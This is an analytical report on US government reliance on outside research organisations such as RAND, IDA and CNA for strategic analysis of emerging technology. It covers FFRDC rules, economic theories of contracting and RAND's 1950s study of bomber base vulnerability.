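# Government reliance on outside research organisations for strategic analysis of emerging technology risk

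## How governments commission strategic analysis from outside

Governments regularly pay outside organisations to work out what a new technology means for national security. The practice goes back to the Second World War in the United States. The organisations range from research centres funded almost entirely by one agency to think tanks that take no government money. Nuclear weapons and missiles were early subjects, and a recent one is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People have long disputed whether a government that can order analysis from outside keeps enough expertise of its own to ask good questions and to tell a sound answer from a poor one.

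Strategic analysis is the study of what a technology or a rival means for a state's long-term security and how the state should respond. One example is an assessment of whether the United States should restrict chip exports to slow a rival's AI development, given how the rival is likely to react. Such an assessment may well rest on tests of whether particular AI models can write malicious code, but those tests are not themselves strategic analysis.

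The analysis draws on strategic theory, a set of general ideas about how rivals will act and which policies are stable. The best-known example is deterrence. According to nuclear deterrence theory, a state will not attack an opponent that could survive the attack and retaliate. Theorists concluded from this that weapons able to survive a surprise attack make war less likely.

Internal analytic capacity is the ability of a government's own staff to frame questions, do analysis and judge analysis done by others. Staff can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, an official who could never have written an outside report on AI and the vulnerability of missile submarines may still see that its conclusion depends on one optimistic assumption about sensors.

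### From the government office to the donor-funded think tank

Some government offices have their own civil servants do the analysis, as the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research does. An office can also keep a small staff and buy most of its research, as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment did for decades after its founding in 1973. Its staff chose long-range questions about American and rival military strength, and contractors wrote many of the studies.

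A federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, is a research body that a contractor runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. A Congressional Research Service background report, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), distinguishes three types. Laboratories develop and prototype technology. Systems engineering centres help agencies specify, integrate and test complex systems. Study and analysis centres, the most relevant type here, advise on policy and strategy. Three non-profit organisations run the Pentagon's five study and analysis centres: RAND, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) and the CNA Corporation, whose centre serves the Navy.

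University-affiliated research centres, like FFRDCs, have long ties to a sponsor and access to sensitive information, but each belongs to a university and must have education as part of its mission. Gallo counts 15, all with Pentagon sponsors. They have more freedom than FFRDCs to compete for other contracts. The Pentagon also supervises them less closely than defence FFRDCs, whose primary sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. They vary enormously in size, with federal agencies committing $355,000 to one centre in FY2023 and $963 million to another.

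In a looser arrangement, an agency can hire a consulting firm for a defined task, and the relationship may end when the firm delivers its work. Congress or a president can also set up a temporary commission, such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which delivered its final report in 2021. A think tank funded by donations has no government client, and officials are free to ignore what it writes.

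These arrangements differ in who controls the research question, access to classified information and the finished text. The usual American terms are as follows, though individual contracts vary widely.

| Arrangement | Who picks the question | Who sees secret data | Who owns the result | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's own office | Officials | Cleared staff | The government | The government |
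| Office that buys studies | The office, sometimes from a researcher's proposal | Office staff, and cleared contractors study by study | The contract settles it; the government can use the work | Often the contractor, with the office's consent |
| FFRDC | The sponsor, sometimes on Congress's orders | Cleared centre staff, with wider access than ordinary contractors | Usually the centre holds copyright and the government has broad rights of use | The centre, after the sponsor clears the text |
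| University-affiliated centre | The sponsor, for sponsored work | Cleared centre staff | Much as for an FFRDC | The centre, after clearance where the work is sensitive |
| Consultancy contract | The agency | Cleared staff, as the task requires | The contract settles it; the government can use the work | Usually the agency |
| Temporary commission | Congress or the president, within a mandate that members interpret | Cleared members and staff | The government | The commission, sometimes with a secret annex |
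| Donor-funded think tank | The think tank and its donors | As a rule, nobody | The think tank | The think tank |

A label such as "federally funded research and development centre" (FFRDC) describes a contract more than an organisation. RAND runs four FFRDCs, but *About NSRD*, its page on its national security division, also lists work outside the division's FFRDC for the State Department, allied countries' defence organisations and philanthropic foundations. The division draws its project teams from RAND's entire research staff of more than a thousand. The organisation named on a report is therefore a poor guide to who chose the question or what information the researchers could access.

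A centre's operator can also change. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), IDA replaced RAND in December 2003 as operator of the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a small study centre that the National Science Foundation sponsors.

### The rules for federally funded centres

FFRDCs are deliberately set up outside the government because federal limits on pay and hiring do not bind contractors in the same way, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*. The department uses the centres for expertise where it cannot attract and keep enough people itself. This makes it harder to tell whether an agency with many outside analysts and few of its own was weakened by relying on them or hired them because it was already weak.

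The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, sets the terms. The council that oversees it announced a rewrite of the relevant part in *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, has applied the new text since 1 February 2026 under its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The main obligations closely match the older ones that Gallo describes.

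*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text, requires a centre to meet a special long-term need that existing government staff and contractors could not meet as effectively. To do this, the centre gets special access to government employees and facilities, and to data, including private suppliers' proprietary data. Several of the other rules make sense only given that access. An organisation that has seen several missile makers' confidential figures could underbid any of them, so a centre may not use its access to compete with private firms. Its agreement with the sponsor must also bar it from competing for any federal contract except the one to run the centre. This bar does not apply to the parent organisation's other units.

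A centre must also disclose its affairs to its sponsor and stay free of organisational conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *Federal Research* (2019) that an organisation has such a conflict when its other interests or relationships could keep it from giving impartial advice or could give it an unfair competitive advantage. The Pentagon may not fund a centre if one of the centre's directors also sits on the board of a for-profit defence contractor, unless the Pentagon has approved a conflict-of-interest policy covering the directors.

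Agreements run for up to five years, and sponsors usually renew them, for up to five years at a time. RAND has operated Project Air Force, its centre for the Air Force, since 1946. The case for such long ties is that continuity attracts good researchers and gives them time to learn the sponsor's business.

Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre and whether anyone else could do the work. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) describes the Navy's 2021 review of CNA, for which the Navy hired an outside firm that narrowed 1,645 possible alternatives to 21. The Navy concluded that all 21 could do the work in their own fields but that only CNA had every required skill. Looking for a single organisation with every skill will tend to favour the incumbent, because it has spent decades adapting to the sponsor's needs.

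Under American law, an agency that wants to establish a research centre must ensure that the government has the expertise to evaluate the centre's work adequately and objectively. At every renewal, the agency must determine that the criteria for establishing the centre still hold. But the provision includes no test of that expertise. It sets no minimum number of qualified staff and does not require them to work in the office that ordered the study. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision on renewal, and is unlikely to be a neutral judge of the agency's own competence.

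A separate body of law reserves some work for government officials. A 1998 statute defines an "inherently governmental" function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Standard examples are commanding troops, conducting foreign relations and deciding policy. Contractors may prepare the analysis and strategy options from which officials choose a policy, but this work is close to inherently governmental, and in 2011 the White House procurement office issued guidance telling agencies to watch it more closely. The legal distinction between advising and deciding matters less when officials have no independent way to judge the options they are given.

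Congress also sets a yearly ceiling on the defence centres' work. It introduced the ceiling in the 1990s out of concern that the Pentagon was using the centres inefficiently. The ceiling is measured in "staff years of technical effort", each equal to 1,810 paid hours, or roughly one researcher for a year. For FY2021 the limit was 6,053 staff years across all ten defence FFRDCs, including 1,148 for the five study and analysis centres. GAO's spending and staff figures for four of those five imply a price of about $350,000 to $400,000 per staff year.

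The ceiling does not cover intelligence programmes or work for other departments. Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that demand was well above the ceiling and that the excess work had to wait for later years. Every year since 1993, Congress has also barred the Pentagon from setting up new FFRDCs, which is an obstacle to creating a defence centre devoted to AI.

### One study, from question to publication

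In 2016 the Army asked RAND's Arroyo Center, the study centre that serves it, how long-term fiscal trends would affect Army capabilities. GAO reports why the Army chose Arroyo, and most of the other steps in commissioning the study can be inferred from the Pentagon's general procedure.

A study starts with a "work sponsor", the office that wants the answer. The sponsor sets out what it needs, proposes a research design, finds the money and confirms that the topic falls within the centre's agreed fields. For the 2016 study, the Army had a reason to avoid an ordinary contractor, because the work required knowledge of defence planning scenarios, the hypothetical conflicts the Pentagon uses to plan its forces. A company that learned them would have gained an advantage over its competitors.

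The centres began about 600 projects a year for the Pentagon between FY2013 and FY2017, about 93% of them at the department's request. In some cases Congress had ordered the work. The 93% figure is based on formal requests and doesn't show whose idea each study was. Researchers and officials who have worked together for years presumably discuss what would be worth studying.

The request then goes to the primary sponsor, the office responsible for the centre. It decides whether the work suits the centre, how it ranks against other requests and whether enough staff years remain. If it approves, contracting officials issue a task order, which covers one project under a standing contract. The Army awarded Arroyo's present contract, which dates from September 2021, without competition. The contract is worth about $453 million over up to nine years. The Army places orders under it monthly, so a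 new study needs no separate bidding round.

RAND next checks the proposed team for personal conflicts of interest. It does this project by project, because researchers do not know in advance what they will work on during the year. The conflicts it has found are often mundane. One researcher inherited shares mid-project and sold them. Another withdrew from a project that overlapped with a spouse's commercial work.

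Getting the data can be harder, because a security clearance is not enough when the information belongs to private companies. Centres have at times had to ask hundreds of contractors for permission, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. In December 2017 the Pentagon began a three-year pilot scheme with a simpler process. GAO counted 33 projects in it, 18 of them from RAND's National Defense Research Institute. Officials and researchers said the scheme made it feasible to use sensitive data. Still, 11 of the 33 projects left it because the researchers found they did not need the data they had requested.

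The work sponsor monitors progress during the research. RAND also has reviewers from outside the project team read its drafts. The finished product may be a formal report, a white paper or a briefing, and it does not always contain recommendations. Navy officials told GAO that CNA may instead present options and related courses of action.

The work sponsor then usually rates the study for technical quality, timeliness and value. In its questionnaire on Arroyo, the Army asked whether a project had been worth the money. Such ratings measure the work sponsor's satisfaction, which is only weak evidence that the analysis was right, and a work sponsor without much expertise of its own may be unable to tell whether it was.

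The last step is publication. The purchasing rules encourage agencies to share research results with the rest of government and the private sector where national security allows, and the Defense Technical Information Center collects the Pentagon's reports. But a centre normally needs the sponsor's clearance to release a study to the public. If the argument depends on classified scenarios, the full text stays restricted, though the centre may write a public version. People outside government therefore see only some of the centres' work, probably without the most sensitive strategic studies.

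### How much of the money buys strategic analysis

Gallo counts 41 FFRDCs, sponsored by 12 agencies, as of February 2026. The federal government funded more than $31 billion of research and development at them in FY2024, and their share of all federally funded research and development rose from 5% in FY1953 to 17% in FY2024.

Most of this money pays for work other than strategic advice. Of the 41 centres, 26 are laboratories, and one of these, Sandia National Laboratories, spent $4.6 billion in federal research funds in FY2024. The ten study and analysis centres together spent about $885 million, less than 3% of the total. Even that sum overstates spending on strategic analysis, because the largest of the ten, at $248.8 million, serves the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and the smallest studies nuclear waste.

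The Pentagon's five study centres are a better guide. Together they spent about $492 million:

| Centre | Operator | Federally funded R&D, FY2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and Analyses Center | IDA | $234.6 million |
| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA | $100.0 million |
| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | $71.5 million |
| Project Air Force | RAND | $47.8 million |
| Arroyo Center | RAND | $37.7 million |

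Much of the work these five centres do is not strategic analysis either. The studies that GAO describes include one on military pay scales, one on Army recruiting and one on where the Air Force should repair its aircraft. Gallo gives figures only for whole centres, so the share spent on questions about rivals and new technologies is unknown, and it could be a small fraction of the $492 million. That sum also excludes any strategic analysis the government buys from consultancies, university-affiliated centres and think tanks.

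Congress allowed the five defence study centres 1,125 staff years in FY2013 and 1,148 in FY2021, an increase of 2% in eight years. The long rise from 5% to 17% is therefore also poor evidence that the US government increasingly relies on outsiders for strategy.

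## Theory: when buying analysis should help and when it should harm

Economists and officials have argued for decades about when a government should buy outside expertise. They were mostly thinking about laboratories, weapons or prisons, so their arguments apply only partly to strategic analysis. Most of the arguments depend on how well the government can judge what it buys.

### Why the Bell Report accepted contractors

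In July 1961 President Kennedy asked his budget director, David Bell, to review the government's use of research contracts. Federal spending on research and development had risen from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and outside institutions did about 80% of the work. Critics complained that agencies were using contractors to get round civil service rules and were letting contractors take decisions that belonged to officials. The review became the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report. The Secretary of Defense and the head of NASA, whose agencies depended on contractors, also signed it.

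The Bureau concluded that the government should keep relying heavily on outside institutions, because a mix of public and private bodies gave the most room for initiative and competing ideas. It also described more specific advantages.

One way buying analysis can help is through outside organisations' more flexible pay and hiring. The Bureau found non-profit organisations had sometimes let the government assemble a competent research team faster than its own administrative rules would have allowed. It said the government had failed for at least ten years to attract its share of the best new mathematics and physics PhDs. But contractors' better pay also draws people out of government. The Bureau thought contracting had given agencies an alternative to fixing their own deficiencies, and it counted this among the most serious effects of contracting.

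Outside organisations can also share specialists among clients. An office that needs an expert on undersea acoustics for two months a year would waste money by hiring one full time. The Bureau noted that commercial contractors could move people and equipment in and out of government work on demand. This argument is weaker for the Pentagon's study centres, which are not allowed to compete for other federal contracts. A shared expert also has less time to learn how any one client works.

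Finally, outsiders may be free to say what officials cannot, such as that a department's preferred weapon will not work. The Bureau considered detachment and objectivity the main advantages of organisations like RAND, and warned that close control by one agency could limit them. It therefore wanted such organisations to be free to serve many clients, inside and outside government. But it pointed out that the managers of a non-profit organisation have a strong interest in its survival. A centre that needs one sponsor to approve its next contract has a reason to be careful about what it says, so centres can probably speak most freely when they could survive losing any single client.

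### The competence the Bureau wanted government to keep

The Bureau attached the condition that full-time officials answerable to the president and Congress decide what research to fund, who should do it and at what cost, and that they supervise and evaluate the work. Otherwise nobody could hold the government to account for how it spent public money.

Formal authority was not enough. The Bureau also wanted enough expertise inside government that "outside technical advice does not become de facto technical decisionmaking". The executives in charge did not all have to be scientists, but they had to understand the issues and be able to get advice from government specialists as well as outsiders.

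The Bureau used the term "sophisticated buyer" for a government that knows what it wants and how to get it. It admitted that the government often fell short. Officials did not know nearly enough about how to tell good research from bad, or competent research organisations from less competent ones. Where they lacked technical criteria, they tended to check whether a contractor had followed administrative and financial procedures, which they could do without being able to judge the research.

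The Bureau believed that contracting had already damaged the government's own laboratories. Contractors offered better pay and facilities, and often got the more interesting assignments. Government scientists had to help evaluate a growing number of contractors without extra staff, which left them less time for research. Contractors' scientists could often advise top officials directly, while government scientists had to go through the hierarchy. The Bureau also warned that contracts that were each justified on their merits could together erode the government's ability to manage research.

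The Bureau did not want arbitrary limits on contractors. It recommended higher federal pay, more challenging work for government laboratories and more authority for their directors. It also suggested studying a new kind of "government institute", a public body with its own board and pay scale. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, said he had approved the report and urged Congress to reform federal pay that session. A Defense Science Board (1962) subcommittee that was separately studying government laboratories agreed with most of the Bureau's conclusions.

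The Bureau based its findings on existing hearings and studies, questionnaires to 10 agencies and 71 research establishments, and interviews at 28 sites. These sources are good evidence of what people in the system believed, but they do not isolate the effect of contracting. The number of scientists and engineers in research was growing by about 10% a year while the country's total supply grew by 6%, so a general shortage may have caused part of the laboratories' trouble. What happens in a laboratory that loses its best engineers is also only a rough guide to what happens in an office that studies deterrence.

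### Quality that a contract cannot specify

The best-known economic argument against contracting is about what contracts leave out. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that can either employ someone to provide a service or hire a contractor. The contract sets the price and the basic service, but some aspects of quality are too hard to specify. A contract for a strategic study can require a report on three scenarios by a certain date, but it cannot easily require the analysts to search hard for the assumption that would overturn their conclusion.

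In the model, the provider puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cost cutting saves *c(e)* but lowers the value of the service by *b(e)*. The other kind of effort produces an improvement worth *β(i)* after its costs. Each unit of effort costs 1, so the best outcome for society is the one that maximises

*−b(e) + c(e) + β(i) − e − i*.

A contractor can cut costs without permission and keep the savings, while the government bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, however, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximises

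*c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*.

A government employee needs approval for both kinds of change. The government can also replace the employee and still use part of the employee's idea. If *λ*, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the gains that the government cannot get without this employee, the employee maximises

*(λ/2)[−b(e) + c(e) + β(i)] − e − i*.

The contractor cuts costs too much, because it ignores *b(e)*, and does too little to improve quality. The employee does too little to cut costs or improve quality and, unless *λ* is 1, puts even less effort into quality than the contractor does. Contracting is therefore always cheaper in the model, but quality may be higher or lower than with an employee.

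Contracting is clearly better if cost cutting does little harm to quality. Public provision is clearly better if the harm nearly cancels out the savings and either improvements matter little or employees have almost as much reason as contractors to make them. Hart and colleagues concluded that weapons suit contracting, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is very valuable. They thought foreign policy should stay in government because no contract could list everything diplomats may have to do, and a contractor could demand more money whenever the government changed course.

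The model does not clearly show whether governments should buy strategic analysis or produce it themselves. A study of how China would respond to chip export controls is nearly as hard to specify in a contract as diplomacy, and nobody can test it as they would a weapon, which favours doing the work in-house. But new ideas are worth a lot in this field, which favours outsiders.

The model also fits some arrangements better than others. Suppliers are most tempted to cut corners when they get a fixed price and keep whatever they do not spend, as in many consultancy contracts. The model does not cover contracts that reimburse costs, yet the Bureau of the Budget reported that agencies normally paid non-profit research organisations their allowable costs plus a fee. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* also disputes *λ*, objecting that Hart and colleagues simply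 assume public providers are easier to replace. It traces public managers' weak incentives to their lack of control and to softer limits on their budgets.

A larger omission is competition between suppliers, which Hart and colleagues acknowledge would usually strengthen the case for contracting. A school that lowers quality to save money can lose pupils to a better one. They are less hopeful about competition between hospitals, because patients often cannot tell when a hospital has saved money by withholding care.

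### When the seller knows more than the buyer

In the model, the government can see that quality has fallen, even if it could not prove this in court. Officials who buy strategic analysis often cannot see it, so they may be more like the patients than the parents. A mistaken forecast of a rival's behaviour may take ten years to come to light, and a study of how to fight a war may never be tested.

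In 1970 George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers offer a price that reflects average quality, so the owners of good cars withdraw them. Something similar could happen when governments buy studies. If officials cannot recognise careful work, they have no reason to pay extra for it, and organisations that take more care will lose contracts or take less care. Officials may instead choose by reputation or polish, or prefer studies that agree with what they already thought.

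Long relationships reduce the danger, because an organisation that expects to sell studies for decades has a reputation to protect. Publication also helps, since rival experts can point out mistakes. But secret studies get little outside criticism, and concern for reputation only encourages good work if the people judging the organisation can tell good work from bad. In-house analysis does not remove the problem, because a minister may understand a civil servant's model no better than a contractor's.

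### Absorptive capacity

A government might receive an excellent study and still get little from it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, studied the equivalent problem in companies. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

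Part of their case came from psychology. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first language. Likewise, an official who has built a model of a missile exchange should learn more from someone else's model than an official who has never built one.

A government short of such people could hire a second contractor to assess the first one's work. Cohen and Levinthal thought firms could buy absorptive capacity only to a limited extent. Much of what a reader needs is unwritten knowledge of the organisation, such as its routines and who knows what. An outside reviewer could probably find a mathematical error in a study of Taiwan's defence, but might not know that the navy had already rejected one of the study's options for unpublished reasons.

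A single resident expert on AI may not be enough for a whole department. Cohen and Levinthal described a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, but pointed out that the colleagues need some background to understand the translation. They recommended exposing a broad range of staff to new information when a technology is changing fast and it is unclear where that information will matter.

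They also described "lockout", in which a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field and may then miss the signs that the field has become important. A firm needs some absorptive capacity to recognise the value of building more, so it may see no reason to start investing again. If it does notice the signs, catching up has become more expensive. The same could happen to an agency that employs nobody who understands machine learning.

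In-house experts who share a specialised language communicate easily with each other but may dismiss ideas from elsewhere, a tendency known as "not invented here" syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal therefore favoured groups whose members' knowledge only partly overlaps.

It is uncertain how far the theory applies to governments, because it concerns commercial innovation and Cohen and Levinthal tested it on firms' research spending. A firm that misreads a technology may discover its mistake when it loses sales, but a defence ministry may not find out for decades, which could make lockout worse in government. On the other hand, officials who work closely with outside researchers may learn from them, so buying studies could build absorptive capacity as well as depend on it. The theory also does not specify how many experts an office needs, and a few who can read the studies well might be enough.

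### Work that may need to stay public

Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, asked why governments use public bureaucracy so widely if people believe it to be inefficient. He answered that each form of organisation suits some transactions and not others. Public bureaucracy suits "sovereign" transactions, of which foreign affairs is the main example. The chief danger in these transactions is a failure of probity, meaning loyalty and honesty in carrying out the government's mission. Officials with secure jobs and no profit to make have less to gain from disloyalty or dishonesty, so weak incentives, which look like a fault elsewhere, are useful here.

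Dagdeviren and Robertson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of Transaction Cost Theory and Governance of Public Services*, object that the transaction cost framework is underdeveloped and mostly about sovereign administration. They also criticise its treatment of public bureaucracy as a last resort. *Governance as integrity* (2019) uses the history of internal oversight at the United Nations to criticise the framework's account of probity.

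Strategic analysis poses a more basic difficulty because studying foreign policy is different from conducting it. The Bureau of the Budget partly addressed this by advising agencies not to contract out work closely tied to management decisions. By that standard, government staff should write a paper on the president's options the night before a summit, but a contractor could do a two-year study of missile accuracy. Loyalty also has a drawback here, because a loyal official may be the person least willing to write that the policy is failing.

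### A worked example: what are expert reviewers worth?

This example uses invented numbers. An agency buys ten studies a year, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong in a way that matters, so on average three are wrong. Expert reviewers on the agency's staff would catch 70% of the wrong studies and miss an average of 0.9 a year. Untrained reviewers would catch 20% and miss 2.4.

The experts therefore prevent 1.5 missed errors a year. If they cost an extra $0.6 million a year, they pay for themselves when the average missed error costs more than $0.4 million ($0.6 million ÷ 1.5). The extra $0.6 million is about what the Pentagon pays its study centres for one and a half staff years.

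Many studies change nothing, so the $0.4 million threshold is harder to meet than it looks beside the price of a weapons programme. If only one missed error in ten leads to a bad decision, that decision has to cost more than $4 million. The example also leaves out sound studies that reviewers would wrongly reject.

The result depends heavily on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes as the people they review. If the outside organisation's own reviewers have already checked each study, the remaining errors are the ones they overlooked, and government experts with the same training may overlook them too. Suppose that, on average, half of the three wrong studies rest on an assumption that both groups of experts take for granted. If the government experts catch none of these and 70% of the rest, they miss 1.95 wrong studies a year instead of 0.9.

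Untrained reviewers may take the same assumption for granted, or they may be as likely to question it as any other. Experts are worth their extra pay if a missed error costs more, on average, than the amount shown in the table.

| Share of wrong studies in the experts' blind spot | Untrained reviewers have the same blind spot | Untrained reviewers still catch 20% of all wrong studies |
|---|---|---|
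| None | $0.40 million | $0.40 million |
| One quarter | $0.53 million | $0.62 million |
| One half | $0.80 million | $1.33 million |
| Three quarters | $1.60 million | Never: the experts catch fewer |

In the right-hand column, the experts lose all their advantage once the blind spot covers about 71% of the wrong studies. An agency in that position would do better to spend the money on reviewers with a different background than on more of the same kind. This advice applies Cohen and Levinthal's preference for knowledge that only partly overlaps.

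### Four predictions that evidence can test

These arguments lead to four rival predictions about what happens when governments buy analysis.

The hollowing-out claim is that outside work replaces inside capacity. If it is right, an office that buys more studies should later have fewer skilled analysts, or analysts who do less analysis of their own. The order of events matters because a shortage of staff can also be the reason an office buys studies. The Bell Report's account of the laboratories supports the prediction but does not show whether the shortage or the buying came first.

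**Outside work needs inside capacity to be useful.** If the two are complements, as Cohen and Levinthal's work implies, offices with expert staff should ask better questions, catch more errors and make more use of the same studies. When a government closes an internal office, the outside reports it still buys should become less useful. A government that understood this would expand both together, the opposite of hollowing out. But both predictions could hold at once, in which case heavy buying would erode internal capacity and gradually make the purchases less useful.

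**Buying analysis can create demand for more of it.** An office that relies on contractors may lose the ability to do without them, and contractors learn what else they could sell to it. Past purchases should then predict later ones, even after controlling for how much analysis the office needs. Need is hard to control for because an office with a permanent problem will keep buying help with it, though researchers have tried with data on hospitals that repeatedly buy consultancy. The prediction could hold even where the number of in-house staff stays the same.

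**If findings lean towards whoever pays**, studies of the same question should reach different conclusions depending on the sponsor. Such a difference could also arise because sponsors choose researchers who already agree with them, or pick questions with convenient answers, so it would not prove that analysts changed their conclusions to please anyone. The government's own analysts also have an employer to please, so a fair test has to compare outside studies with internal ones and ask which more often gave the government unwelcome findings that turned out to be true.

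## Historical case studies: RAND, nuclear strategy and the Pentagon

People who favour buying strategic analysis from outside government often cite RAND's early work on nuclear weapons. In the 1950s a few of RAND's civilian researchers in California warned the US Air Force that a surprise attack could destroy most of its bombers on the ground. RAND's staff and visitors also wrote much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, and some later took senior jobs in the Pentagon. RAND itself published several of the fullest accounts of these events, so they need careful reading.

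### Why the Air Force set up Project RAND

At the end of the Second World War, the civilian scientists who had helped win it were about to return to their universities and companies. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some of them working on the future of air power. He suggested to Frank Collbohm of the Douglas Aircraft Company that Douglas assemble a group of scientists and engineers. Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a history of RAND's research on air bases, dates the contract for Project RAND to 1 March 1946. According to RAND's *Our History*, the group's first assignment was to design a satellite in three weeks.

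The founders gave the project unusual freedom. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of anniversary essays, lists their principles. RAND would study almost anything that concerned the Air Force, especially long-term questions, choose its own subjects as far as possible, and have ready access to Air Force decision-makers. Sponsors now control the work of defence research centres more closely, so RAND's early record is an imperfect guide to how such centres perform today.

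Douglas was an awkward home for the group because it built aircraft and the researchers advised the Air Force on which aircraft were worth building. Rival manufacturers could suspect the project of favouring Douglas, and Douglas worried that the Air Force would deny it contracts to look impartial. RAND became an independent non-profit corporation in May 1948. The Ford Foundation lent it $1 million interest-free and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*.

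The founders also wanted to avoid the Air Force's conventional wisdom and the usual boundaries between academic disciplines, according to Asterisk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*. RAND had begun with engineers and physical scientists. John Williams, a mathematician and one of its first employees, told General Curtis LeMay, who supervised the project, that it also needed economists and other specialists. This wider group produced the study that established RAND's reputation.

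### How the bomber study changed the question

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the work. The full report, by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, is *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (RAND R-266, 1954).

The Air Force needed overseas bases because its main bomber, the B-47, had a short range. The jet could hit a target up to 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but Soviet industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force's plans for 1956 included about 1,600 B-47s. In peacetime most would stay at about 30 American bases, and once war began nearly all would move to about 70 bases overseas.

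The expected answer was a list of sites from which the bombers could attack most effectively. According to RAND's anniversary essays, Air Force planners had implicitly assumed that they would get enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers first. If that was right, the vulnerability of the bases mattered little. Wohlstetter's team instead asked which system of bases would leave the United States with the most striking power if Soviet bombers were attacking those bases at the same time.

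This changed what counted as a good site. The team looked at the distances from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the bases from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A site near the Soviet Union is close to its targets and the entry points, but also close to the Soviet bomber bases. The team then worked out how each distance would affect the aircraft, fuel and defences needed and the number of bombers lost, and compared four basing systems.

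| System | How the B-47s would operate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | From bases near the Soviet Union, returning there between strikes | Very vulnerable to atomic attack |
| Intermediate overseas bases | The same, from bases further back | Long flights, and still vulnerable |
| US bases with air refuelling | From the United States, with tanker aircraft supplying fuel in flight | Tankers use up most of the budget |
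| US bases with ground refuelling | From the United States, with short stops for fuel at overseas bases | Depends on access to many overseas stops |

Air refuelling was expensive because of the tankers. Extending a B-47's radius to 3,600 nautical miles with tankers tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 nautical miles multiplied the cost by ten. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15% to the three-year cost of buying and operating a wing of B-47s. A campaign to destroy 80% of a chosen set of Soviet industrial targets would have cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

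The most alarming results concerned surprise attack. The team considered a single mass raid that aimed 120 atomic bombs at Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that operated the bombers. Even with the defences planned for 1956, the raid could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers if there was too little warning. Adequate warning would let crews fly most of them to safety and keep losses below 20%.

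Overseas bases had no such remedy, because warning times were too short for evacuation. Five-sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. The team calculated that a small number of bombs could destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States. A bomber that stopped near enemy territory only to refuel would be on the ground for two or three hours, so Soviet bombers would usually find the base empty.

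The Air Force had a serious argument for staying overseas because bombers based there could strike more often. In their earlier working paper *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered the possibility that an overseas force could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. They noted that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight. According to the 1954 report, even if overseas bombers flew twice as often, the ground-refuelled system would destroy targets faster for the same money. An overseas force had to spend too much of its budget on supplies, defences and aircraft that it would lose before they took off.

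The recommendation also did not depend on a precise estimate of future Soviet strength. Against an attack with 30 bombs and 200 bombers, the advanced overseas system cost less than the air-refuelled system but more than the ground-refuelled one. Against 120 bombs and 400 bombers, the overseas system cost as much as the air-refuelled one. The ground-refuelled system did well in both cases. Choosing the option that does well across a wide range of assumptions about a rival is useful whenever intelligence is poor.

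The analysis had limits. Most of the campaigns the team simulated were against Soviet industry, and all used bombers the Air Force already planned to buy. Wohlstetter and colleagues conceded that overseas bases had an advantage in attacks meant to slow an advancing army.

### What the Air Force accepted and what it rejected

The team did most of its persuading before it finished the report. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had the work speeded up. A 32-page top secret summary came out in March 1953, and the researchers presented their findings to the headquarters staff and at several commands. They pressed their case so aggressively that they made opponents in the Air Force. They also faced some opposition within RAND. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who contributed to the anniversary volume, wrote that people with radical ideas often had to get past sceptical colleagues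 and a nervous management before they could argue with the client.

The Air Force had people who could check the findings. A committee of its own staff reported on the study in September 1953, and officers at headquarters and Strategic Air Command had helped the researchers during the work. The classic success of outside analysis therefore fits the prediction that such analysis needs in-house expertise to be useful.

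The Air Force accepted the warning about vulnerability but not the main recommendation. It chose air refuelling, which the team had judged far too expensive. Vick and Ashby give several reasons. Air Force leaders thought, correctly, that the country would pay for the tankers. LeMay, who now led Strategic Air Command, wanted more long-range B-52 bombers and freedom from overseas bases. Soviet progress on the hydrogen bomb had also made forward refuelling bases more dangerous.

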